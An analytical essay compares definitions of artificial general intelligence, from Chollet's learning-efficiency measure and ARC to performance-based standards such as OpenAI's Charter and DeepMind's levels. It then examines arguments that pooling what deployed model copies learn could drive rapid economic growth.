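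Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that no computable method can even stay within a fixed distance of the right answer. Generalisation difficulty also depends on the choice of programming language. Switching languages changes every program length by at most a constant, which theorists usually treat as harmless, but generalisation difficulty is a ratio, so a constant can change it greatly. In Gurevich's example, the missing part is 1 bit and the whole is 100, so the difficulty is 1/100 and the task is trivially easy. In another language where both are a million bits longer, the difficulty is 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, which makes the same task about as hard as possible.

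One reply is to use a single language with as little built-in information as possible. Gurevich accepts this in principle. It would make results consistent, but someone still has to choose the language. The choice matters most for short puzzles, whose solutions may be shorter than a program that translates between two languages.

Legg and Hutter's measure has the same weakness. They expected the choice of language (strictly, of the idealised computer that runs the programs) to matter little for highly intelligent agents, provided the computer was simple. Eight years later, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that a suitable choice can push almost any program's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. It can also push the score of AIXI, the theoretical agent that is supposed to be the most intelligent possible, arbitrarily close to the minimum.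 Their proofs use computers that give great weight to a world in which any departure from one fixed way of behaving means zero reward forever. They call the resulting score "entirely subjective". These computers are contrived, but ruling them out requires a standard for what counts as natural. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that if naturalness is measured against a reference computer, someone still has to choose that computer.

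Legg and Hutter have a good defence of definitions that nobody can compute. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, a property no one can fully check. If they defined randomness by a list of tests instead, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. So it's better to define the ideal itself and keep improving the tests.

This defence only partly works for Chollet, because he set out to give a definition that researchers could act on. The paper proposes working with computable approximations. Gurevich notes that Chollet proves no theorems with the theory and suggests treating it as inspiration, which seems the fairest reading. The formula specifies what a comparison has to control for more precisely than a slogan would, but nobody has a procedure for using it to calculate a score for a bookkeeper or a language model.

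### Whose tasks and whose knowledge

Someone has to choose the scope and the values ω_T, and different choices can reverse a ranking. A system that learns languages quickly and geometry slowly will outrank one with the opposite strengths if languages are given more value. Chollet accepts this and argues that no choice is neutral. Human bodies can climb Everest and swim the Channel, far more than they evolved to do, yet they're useless on the surface of Venus. Chollet thinks human minds are limited in a similar way. People are good at finding short routes between points on a map but terrible at finding the longest one, and they can hardly handle four-dimensional shapes. So Chollet wants to measure AI against human intelligence, on tasks that matter to people, and rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible minds.

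Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that this makes the definition anthropocentric. That would be a serious fault in a universal definition, which Chen seeks, but Chollet isn't trying to write one. Humans are the obvious standard of comparison for judging whether AI can learn human jobs.

Chen also objects that children learn better than adults in many studies, so the definition seems to imply that people get less intelligent as they grow up. A defender could accept this for fluid intelligence and say that adults make up for it with knowledge, but it still sounds odd to call a child more intelligent than an adult.

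Chen also imagines one student who learns quickly up to 90% and then slows down, and another who starts slowly but is faster near the end. Chen says the definition assumes a constant rate of learning. The formula doesn't, because it adds up all the information a learner needed to reach a fixed threshold. But the ranking can depend on the threshold, since the first student may well rank higher with a threshold of 80% and the second with a threshold of 99%.

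Turing Award winner Leslie Valiant asked Gurevich the broader question of what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. Valiant doubts that any model covers everything people ordinarily mean by intelligence. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful for research, not that it is the one true definition.

### The cost of computing

Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and see the same examples, but one solves a puzzle after trying a billion candidate programs and the other after trying three. The formula gives both the same result because it measures only information and doesn't include the amount of computation.

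Chollet lists computing, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that could be added to his formula, but he chose information efficiency as the most useful for guiding research in 2019. Legg and Hutter argue that resource limits don't belong in a definition of intelligence at all. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just for having a smaller brain. That example is a good reason to leave resource use out of the definition, though an employer comparing an AI system with a trainee would still have to consider it.

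### The ARC puzzles

Since nobody can compute the formula, Chollet designed a test that tries to hold its hard-to-measure terms constant. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows an average of 3.3 pairs of grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. In one puzzle, a red shape slides until it touches a blue one, and in another, a diagonal line bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has three attempts to build the second, including its height and width. Every cell must be right.

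The main design choices correspond to parts of the formula:

- To limit experience, each puzzle comes with only a handful of examples. Chollet wrote most puzzles by hand, because a program that generated them would let developers produce unlimited practice material or work out how the generator operates.
- To equalise priors, the puzzles should require only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, the basic assumptions that people seem to be born with or acquire very early. These concern objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Language and pictures of real things are absent.
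- To ensure some generalisation difficulty, every puzzle is different, and 200 of the 600 evaluation puzzles stay private, so that developers can't solve them in advance and write the answers into a program.

The score is the fraction of puzzles solved, which is a measure of skill. It indicates learning efficiency only to the extent that test-takers start with the same prior knowledge. Under Chollet's rules, systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes shouldn't take it. A strict reading would exclude any language model pretrained on the internet. Keeping the puzzles private helps, but it can't remove what a model has already learned about similar puzzles.

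Others question whether coloured grids are a good sample of learning. The blog post *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* calls them anthropocentric because they suit human eyes, and says plain lists would be more natural. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle, and that its creators keep substantial control over its design and revision.

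Chollet had raised several of these problems in the original paper. Nobody had measured how much generalisation each puzzle required, or shown that success at ARC predicted success at anything else. The evidence that people could solve every puzzle came from three high-IQ volunteers, at least one of whom had solved each puzzle. Chollet thought it would be better to let test-takers ask for new examples and to score them by how much feedback they needed, which is closer to the formula. ARC-AGI-3, a much later version, does use interactive games. He also suggested training a program on Dota 2 and then measuring how quickly it learned a different game of the same type.

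Chollet expected that a program as good as people at ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but called this "highly speculative". In 1973 the AI pioneer Allen Newell had similar hopes for chess, because people need planning, memory and several kinds of learning to play it. Deep Blue later won without most of these abilities. Chollet acknowledged that ARC might have the same weakness, and planned public competitions to reveal any shortcuts.

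## The case that general intelligence is what a system can already do

Chollet designed the original ARC to measure learning, but its score counts only solved puzzles. People who define AGI by performance think the definition should be based on finished work anyway. A system that could do most jobs on its first day would disrupt the job market just as much whether its skills came from a huge amount of training text or from fast learning.

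In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues argue that what a machine can do is much easier to measure than whether it thinks, and more useful for judging its effects. Their first principle for defining AGI is to look at capabilities and ignore the process behind them. They point out that language models succeeded without learning the way people do, which suggests that AGI doesn't need to copy human methods.

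### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI's Charter, from 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sutskever once put his name to almost the same words. Brockman and Sutskever, in *The OpenAI Mission*, a 2019 blog post, wrote "automated systems" instead of "highly autonomous systems" and kept the rest. (Greg Brockman is now OpenAI's president.)

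Defining general intelligence by results seems well suited to promises and contracts. OpenAI's Charter commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, and to start helping that rival. The commitment would typically apply once the rival had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes how OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also depended on AGI. If OpenAI's board declared that it had achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its rights to any later technology, but the contract never clearly defined AGI. In 2023 the companies added a second trigger, profits on the order of $100 billion. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel would have to confirm any declaration. In April 2026 they replaced the condition with fixed dates.

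The phrase "economically valuable" is part of the problem. Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance researcher at the University of Sydney, told Information Age (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026) that what counts as valuable work depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. A change in wages could therefore make a system count as AGI even if the system itself stayed the same.

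Morris and colleagues add that some tasks that need intelligence, such as artistic ones, may have no clear price. They also object that a system produces no economic value until someone deploys it, so a legal ban could stop a fully capable system from qualifying. They would declare AGI as soon as tests showed the system could do the tasks. They call this principle "potential, not deployment", using "potential" to mean ability the system has already demonstrated, not its potential to learn.

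### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues, all of them at Google DeepMind, grade systems by depth and breadth. They have five levels of depth:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- Expert: at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- Exceptional: at or above the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

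The paper classes a system's breadth as either narrow or general. It rates Deep Blue as exceptional but narrow. It classes ChatGPT, as of September 2023, as an emerging AGI because it was competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks.

A competent AGI has to match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. The comparison is with people who have the relevant skill, such as bookkeepers for bookkeeping and fluent writers of English for English essays. Very few people could match the median bookkeeper, translator and programmer all at once, so Sutskever's complaint that a human being wouldn't be an AGI applies here too. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's standard higher, at the exceptional level.

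They didn't propose a benchmark, but they expect a system would have to pass a very high percentage of tasks, though probably not all, and they want testers to keep adding new ones. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the scheme makes generality all or nothing. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they prefer five levels based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that no institution has a set procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks. That leaves a lot of discretion to a company whose own models would be among those graded.

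### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard closer to what one person can do, defining AGI as AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". It excludes the combined expertise of all people. It also excludes economic value, since the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. Only an unusually proficient adult would still get full marks, because that requires doing well at everything on the list.

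The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of more than a century of statistical work on human ability tests. Hendrycks and colleagues give each of ten abilities 10 points and divide those among narrower skills. Mathematics, for example, has 2 points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. The paper describes the tasks but has no fixed set of questions. A person tries the tasks on a system and awards the points, so two graders can disagree.

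| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are out of date because both models are far behind current ones. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the project's website.

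The models' zero scores for memory storage are the most relevant result for the dispute about learning. In one sample task, the system has to format a balance sheet to a standard the user discussed with it earlier in the week. In another, it has to remind the user what is on their grocery list. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, because a model that can't store anything has to relearn the context in every interaction.

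A newer system might do much better on such tasks with the help of extra software. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), a test by the product's own developers, reports 95.6% on LongMemEval, a different test of memory. But Hendrycks and colleagues regard long inputs and database searches as workarounds that hide a missing ability. That is a strange position for a performance definition, because it discounts a correct answer based on how the system produced it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later framework from Google DeepMind, proposes testing the whole system with its built-in tools. It admits that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on the harness around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

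Weighting all ten scores equally is also open to question. A system that retains no new information loses only a tenth of the total, and Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether such a system can really be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system with 90 points that couldn't store new information would be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

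*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead uses geometric means, which multiply the scores together and take a root. GPT-5's four working-memory scores, as percentages, were 100, 0, 25 and 50. Their ordinary average is 43.8, but the paper's geometric mean is 1.9 (a strict one would be zero, because one score is zero). If the ten main abilities were combined this way, a system that stored no new information would score close to zero overall, however much it already knew.

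### Objections to the learning definition

The most practical objection is that users need results now. A firm that needs its accounts by Friday can't use a system that won't be good at accounting until June. In an interview for Musser's Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel told Musser that GPT-6 Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, but does it faster, so he gets more done. That benefit doesn't depend on how well Astra learns.

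But the firm will also need its accounts next year, after the tax rules have changed. Morris and colleagues accept this, and call the ability to learn new skills "essential to generality" because nobody can prepare a system for every use in advance. The objection is strong for a single purchase but weakens the longer the buyer expects to keep the system.

A deeper objection is that knowledge is much of what makes learning fast, so nobody can separate what a system knows from how quickly it learns. The bookkeeper settles in quickly at the fifth firm because of what they learned at the first four. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, gives this objection some indirect support. In about three quarters of the failures, the agent failed to understand the task or choose a sensible approach, and the paper concludes that the main bottleneck was knowledge of the field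 rather than the ability to carry out the work. If so, teaching an agent more about a profession could be the quickest way to make it good at new tasks in that profession.

This is a serious problem for Chollet, whose formula has to subtract prior knowledge that nobody can measure. It matters much less to Sutskever, who only needs a system that picks up new jobs quickly, whatever it knew beforehand. An employer can time that without knowing where the speed came from. Prior knowledge can also slow learning, as when Wang and colleagues' networks learned unrelated slot machines more slowly because of what they had learned from linked ones. Joscha Bach, another researcher in Musser's article, would still like to see knowledge and learning separated. He thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn much better.

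People also start with whatever evolution built in. Hendrycks and colleagues describe human cognition as many distinct abilities "honed by evolution". On this view, pretraining is partly a substitute for evolution, and a fair comparison of how much data a model and a teenager need has to count what the teenager inherited. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the abilities of several recent AI systems and found that object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight, was among the weakest, although human babies have it within about a year.

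This counts against strong claims about how efficiently people learn, but it only slightly weakens the definition, which allows the ability to learn to be inherited. A newborn has its whole inheritance but can't do any job, and it needs about twenty years of learning to become a bookkeeper. The genome also limits how much evolution could pass on. It has about three billion letters, which is less than a gigabyte of data and far less than the text used in pretraining. That leaves room for useful assumptions about objects and people, and for a good way of learning, but not for all the facts a veteran bookkeeper knows.

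The last objection is that testers can observe potential only through performance. To find out whether an apprentice learns quickly, they have to give it a task and see how well it does. Even a correct answer may not show that it has learned the skill. *PotARCin* (2026) tested models on ARC puzzles and on five other tests of each puzzle's rule (definition, classification, generation, editing and inversion). On one set of ARC's training puzzles, GPT-5.4 at its low setting produced the right grid 84% of the time but passed all five other tests on only 47% of puzzles. On a second set, Claude Opus 4.6, also at a low setting, got 64% of the grids right and passed all five other tests on 8% of puzzles.

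These results are a good reason to test learning more thoroughly, but not to stop caring about it, because the same problem arises with any ability. Nobody can observe strength without watching someone lift something, yet a person's strength is different from the list of things they have lifted so far. Testers can also choose which performance to record, as Harlow did with the monkeys' second choices.

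Performance definitions also require inference, because passing the tested tasks is only evidence that a system can do untested ones. Morris and colleagues would accept a system as generally intelligent if it passed most of a large and growing benchmark, on the assumption that its remaining failures would be too unusual to matter in practice.

### Had AGI arrived in September 2026?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI companies and a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

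OpenAI's own leaders didn't agree. According to Huxiu, Sam Altman had recently said that the company hadn't quite reached AGI but would have an internal system he'd call AGI by the end of the year, while research chief Mark Chen put progress at 80%. Information Age reported that Altman also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

A week after the release, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed since Turing. The society concluded that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. Some rows of its comparison rely on evidence from earlier GPT models, because nobody had run those tests on Astra. The verdict depends heavily on the definition:

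- **OpenAI's Charter:** not shown. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on *Agents' Last Exam*, and the results the society lists don't cover physical work. Huxiu adds that the length of task Astra can handle alone falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes if the user wants it to succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time. That is a long way from "highly autonomous" for most jobs.
- **Levels of AGI:** arguably a competent AGI. Astra got 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. But nobody has fixed the list of tasks that would settle it.
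- **Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities:** probably not. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, from a research and consulting firm, notes that Astra's learning "dies with the run", which would cost it points for storage unless graders gave credit for outside memory.
- **Chollet's learning efficiency:** promising. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, though the test's makers warn that a top score doesn't prove AGI.
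- **Breadth alone:** yes, and years earlier. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could do so many things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Morris and colleagues reply that breadth isn't enough if the answers are unreliable.

Forrester concluded that Astra met its August 2025 criteria for general intelligence. These require software to pursue goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Forrester judged that Astra easily met the requirement for tools but barely met the one for learning.

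The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age he was confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right. A handful of such failures could disqualify a system under a definition that requires every human ability, but not under Levels of AGI or the Charter, which both refer to *most* tasks.

The society also warns against adding up the abilities of different systems. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model stronger than Astra produced the proposed proof. Astra formalised and checked it, so it deserves credit only for that work.

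### Learning as one of the things a system can do

Most of these performance definitions include learning as one kind of performance. *Levels of AGI* includes learning new skills in its description of a general system. Hendrycks and colleagues assign a tenth of their points to memory storage and one more point to working out a hidden sorting rule from feedback. GPT-5 did not earn the point for the sorting rule.

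Burnell and colleagues include learning and memory among their ten faculties. Failing to take in a new fact is a failure of learning, and losing it later is a failure of memory. They list six kinds of learning, including learning from practice and from watching others, and say that robust systems should keep what they learn over time. In their view, a system that falls behind people in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. They have published only hypothetical profiles so far and say existing tests cover learning poorly.

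The combination goes back to *Artificial General Intelligence*, the book that gave the field its name. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind and a co-author of both its frameworks, suggested the title to Goertzel in 2001. The book called for systems that could solve a variety of complex problems and learn to solve ones they hadn't known about when they were created.

The veteran bookkeeper with frozen weights would fail most of these standards, even if it knew every trade as well as it knew accounting. It would clearly qualify only under the Charter, provided it outperformed people at most valuable work. An apprentice that learns as well as any person but hasn't studied much yet is a harder case. Sutskever would already count it as generally intelligent, while Hendrycks and colleagues would wait until it knew some history and calculus.

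## The case for explosive growth from copies that pool what they learn

One copy of a program that learns bookkeeping as fast as a person does would be useful to one firm. Its developer could also run a thousand copies in a thousand firms and combine what they learn. Patel (2025) based a forecast on this possibility in a June essay, *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*.

Patel's essay is pessimistic about the near future. He thought that if AI progress had stopped when he wrote, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, because models couldn't get better at a job the way employees do. He therefore expected their value to jump once they could. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands a channel and its audience as well as a human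 editor would.

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers build a model that learns on the job as well as a person does.
2. They deploy copies throughout the economy, in different jobs.
3. Each copy learns its own job.
4. The developers merge what the copies have learned into one model.
5. That model can do every job that any copy has learned, which no person can.

Patel calls the result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", as opposed to one where AI systems write the code for smarter successors. He thinks the merged model could in effect become a superintelligence without further progress in algorithms. That is true only if developers already have a working method of merging.

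The first step is also an assumption, and Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects that AI progress doesn't depend on this kind of learning.

The superintelligence in step 5 comes from breadth. The merged model might keep books no better than a good bookkeeper, but it would also know contract law, logistics and sales, and could notice when a contract clause would cause a tax problem. An explosion also needs a feedback loop. Patel described one in August 2026, in which a better model attracts more users with harder work, and their feedback improves the model further.

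### Why people can't merge what they know

Bookkeepers pass on what they know through speech, writing and demonstration, which is slow and leaves out a lot. There is no simple way to copy it directly from one brain to another, because learning changes the connections between neurons and no two brains have the same wiring. When an experienced bookkeeper retires, much of what they learned is lost.

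Copies of a model start with identical weights. If one copy improves, its weights have changed, and the developer can make the same changes to all the others.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, added that copying would make hiring easier. Employers struggle to tell which candidates are good, and a bad hire is expensive. Copying a model that has already done well is much less risky, and the copy could read all of a firm's messages and documents within minutes.

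### Three ways to build a hive mind

The December essay describes merging in more detail, using an account Patel credits to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Agents do jobs, then bring what they have learned back to a "hive mind" model, which absorbs it in batches. Each agent can be a specialist, with a general "cognitive core" and whatever knowledge its job requires. This partly answers Goldfeder and colleagues' case for specialists, because the agents doing the jobs would still be specialists. But the hive mind would have to hold everything, so the problem of unrelated tasks interfering with each other would move there.

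The simplest way to merge is to train one model on everyone's records. Cursor, which makes a code editor, already does this with its programming model, Composer, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' reactions into scores, and uses reinforcement learning to adjust all the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing important has got worse. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison using Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are small and limited to one profession, but they come from a working product.

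Popular reinforcement learning algorithms have a model attempt the same task several times and then favour the attempts that went better than average. This is hard to do on real jobs, because a deployed agent usually gets only one attempt at a task such as filing a tax return. *CLaaS* (2026) tries to solve this problem with a system that updates a model behind an ordinary chat interface.

Developers could also start with a cruder method. In a comment on Patel's June essay, someone who helped write the scenario *AI 2027* describes a company that adds another round of training every week, and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real jobs.

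A second way is distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the output of others. The hive mind would practise answering accounting questions as the accounting agent does, and legal questions as the legal agent does. This works even if the agents differ in size or design. However, imitation passes on only what the practice questions bring out. If no question involves the supplier that always bills freight twice, the hive mind won't learn about it.

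The third way is to average the weights. For each specialist, the developer subtracts the starting weights from the final ones to find what training changed. The developer then averages these changes and adds the result to the starting model. This takes very little computing. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, tested averaging and three related methods on specialists in nine fields, including algebra, biology and programming. They created 10,866 merged models in a range of sizes, and found that the average prediction error followed a simple formula:

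error ≈ floor + A ÷ (k + b)

Here k is the number of specialists, A sets how much merging can help, and b is a small correction. Larger models have a lower floor. If b is zero, going from one specialist to five removes 80% of the error above the floor, and going from five to nine removes only another 9 percentage points. So most of the benefit comes from the first five or six specialists.

This is discouraging for anyone who wants to merge the lessons from thousands of jobs by averaging. Averaging a thousand specialists preserves the changes they all share but shrinks a change that only one of them made to a thousandth of its size, so a lesson that only one specialist learned almost disappears. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel acknowledges that combining separately updated weights may be harder than updating one customer's model, but he expects developers to solve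 the problem eventually.

### How much do extra copies teach?

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) measured the benefit of pooling experience across up to 96 two-armed robots. In the hardest test of scale, the robots learned to pack a phone, charger, cable, case and manual into a box. People first trained the model with demonstrations and corrections. The robots then practised on their own, while operators marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the table.

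The training software pooled the successful attempts from every robot. When a robot failed, the software searched the pool for similar moments and gave them extra weight in training. The researchers then tested the shared model on two robots that hadn't contributed any practice, with 120 attempts in total.

| Robots practising | Success rate | Failures in 120 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.8% | 59 |
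| 8 | 70.8% | 35 |
| 16 | 86.7% | 16 |
| 32 | 92.5% | 9 |
| 64 | 95.0% | 6 |
| 96 | 98.3% | 2 |

Whether returns diminish depends on whether you measure successes or failures. Going from 4 robots to 8 raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, while going from 32 to 64 raised it by only 2.5. But as the fleet grew, failures kept falling by roughly the same factor, and a fleet 24 times as large had about a thirtieth as many. The last figure is based on just two failures, so luck may have played a part.

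Pooling can also make a model worse. The model succeeded 79.2% of the time before this practice began, and fleets of 4 and 8 robots lowered that rate. The researchers suspect that small fleets didn't collect enough varied successes. Results also depended heavily on how the software chose lessons. Without the search for relevant successes, 16 robots succeeded only 64.2% of the time, less often than 8 robots with the search.

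Every robot practised for the same length of time, so larger fleets had more practice in total. That is a fair test of what a company would gain from a larger fleet, since 96 robots can get as much practice in a day as one robot gets in 96 days. But the robots in each run all did the same task, so the experiment shows how much packers can learn from other packers and is little evidence of how much a bookkeeper could learn from a packer.

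In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) came a bit closer to answering that question. They had a small language model learn grid puzzles from one, two or four users at once, each with 25 kinds of puzzle that no other user had. They then froze the model and tested it on 100 unfamiliar puzzles, counting the wrong attempts and extra examples it needed (a failed puzzle counted as the maximum). Compared with the same model before this learning, it needed 29% less feedback after learning from one user, 40% less after two, and 39% less after four.

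Adding the second user's puzzles seemed to help the model with unfamiliar puzzles, but adding the next two users' puzzles made no measurable difference. The model was learning by imitating a single stronger model, so the limit may have come from that stronger model rather than from pooling.

### Patel's concession about diminishing returns

In December 2025 Patel himself said he expected diminishing returns from adding copies. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a lot, and the next thousand would learn less. He doubted that the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if the gains followed a power law, meaning they would grow in proportion to the number of copies raised to some fixed power.

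To see what that could mean, suppose the power is 0.3, a number chosen purely for illustration. Going from 1,000 copies to 1,000,000 then multiplies the skill gained by

1,000^0.3 ≈ 8

and not by 1,000. Each doubling of the gain takes about ten times as many copies, and the millionth copy adds less than a hundredth of what the thousandth did.

This only slightly weakens the case for a superintelligence that knows every job, because returns diminish among copies that do the same work, and breadth only requires enough copies in each kind of work. The case for an explosion suffers more. With an exponent of 0.3, each doubling of the gain would have to bring in ten times as many copies to keep the loop going. That could happen once, when AI becomes better value than hiring a person, but it seems unlikely to happen many times in a row because jobs and chips are limited.

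One reply is that in some jobs the rare cases matter most. Suppose a dangerous machine fault turns up once in a million working days. An engineer who works 250 days a year for 40 years has about a 1% chance of ever seeing it. If a thousand copies work the same 250 days a year, there is about a 22% chance that at least one sees it within a year. A million copies would see it around 250 times a year, and every one of them could learn from it.

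The robots' results partly support this reply. Going from a 95% success rate to 98.3% removes two thirds of the failures. Patel adds that in white-collar work a disproportionate share of the value comes from the very best people, so the last improvements in skill may be worth more than the first. The reply is strong for medicine or aircraft maintenance but weak for routine bookkeeping.

The December essay also contains an example that poses a problem for pooling. Patel describes a dinner attended by a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher at the dinner said it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because each lab prepares its slides differently, and it isn't worth building a training programme for every such task in every lab. Labs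 need a model that can learn the task on the job, as a new colleague would.

That is a good argument for on-the-job learning, but it also implies a limit on what copies can teach each other. Most of what a copy learns may apply to only one lab, in which case the other copies can't use it. If most of it applies everywhere, the early copies will soon have learned nearly all there is. The most useful thing to pool may be skill at learning new workplaces. After working in a thousand labs, the merged model might adapt to the next one in an hour, as our bookkeeper adapted quickly to the fifth firm. Lenton and colleagues' puzzle results are modest evidence that a model can improve in this way.

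### From skilled copies to economic growth

In his interview with Patel, Sutskever said he expected rapid growth because businesses would have a strong incentive to use an AI that learns jobs quickly, unless regulation stopped them. He found the speed hard to predict because the world is very big and different parts of it move at different speeds, but he expected countries with friendlier rules to grow faster.

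Patel is less worried about slow adoption. Borrowing a point from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, he notes that skilled, experienced immigrants join a new economy almost immediately, and argues that an AI with the same abilities could too. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he thinks firms would willingly spend trillions on AI that could replace them. The comparison with immigrants works well for a single firm that needs one more employee, but less well for a whole economy, because no country has ever had to find work for a labour force that doubled within a few months.

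Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's June essay that the merged model might not become a superintelligence so quickly if efficient learning takes a lot of computing. He estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, and expected that companies would soon use 10^27, more than 3,000 lifetimes' worth, for a single training run. If a machine could learn as efficiently as a person while using no more computing than a brain, one such run would make it vastly superhuman. Greenblatt concluded that AI systems must either learn less efficiently than people or use more computing for each lesson. In the second case, having a thousand copies each learn a different job could be very expensive.

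Patel and Sutskever also disagreed about who would benefit. Patel thought that the first company to build a human-like learner could put a copy in every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but had a "strong intuition" that it wouldn't happen. He expected competing companies to specialise. A company that had used huge amounts of computing and experience to become excellent at litigation, for example, would be hard to catch, so others would prefer to get good at something else. Patel pointed out that this requires several companies to have such a learner at about the same time.

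### Patel's predictions of August 2026

In December 2025, Patel didn't expect a runaway leader either. He thought the first version of continual learning would be partial, and that rivals would figure out how it worked and improve on it. Earlier advantages that people had expected to keep growing, such as data from chatbot users, had done very little to reduce competition.

By August 2026 he was predicting that leaders would pull further ahead. If the best model gets the most users and the hardest work, it also gets the most useful experience. These two views are partly compatible, because rivals can copy a method much more easily than a year of another company's experience. But diminishing returns would reduce the advantage. If the skill gained grows with the number of copies raised to the power of 0.3, a company with ten times as many copies as its rival would gain only about twice as much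 skill.

Patel also expects companies to release their best models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February and released it to the public in June. Once models learn mainly from use, a delay like that would mean losing four months of experience, and a competitor with a slightly worse model could overtake the leader by releasing first. Companies would then be under pressure to shorten any safety testing that delays a release.

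Customers would find it harder to switch suppliers. Today a programmer can start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code. If the model has spent months learning how a firm works, switching would be like firing an experienced employee and training a new one, so suppliers could charge more. The strength of this lock-in depends on where the lessons are stored. *Learning on the Job* (2026) stored agents' lessons outside the weights and found that they stayed useful when moved between models, in both directions. A firm that owns its store of lessons can take them to another supplier, which it couldn't do if they were in weights that its current supplier controls.

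Small customers might have to share a model. Chips run most efficiently when they use one set of weights to handle many requests at once. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 should produce over 2,400 pieces of text at a time. A large company could have enough requests to justify its own weights, but an individual with separate weights might need over 100 times as much computing per request.

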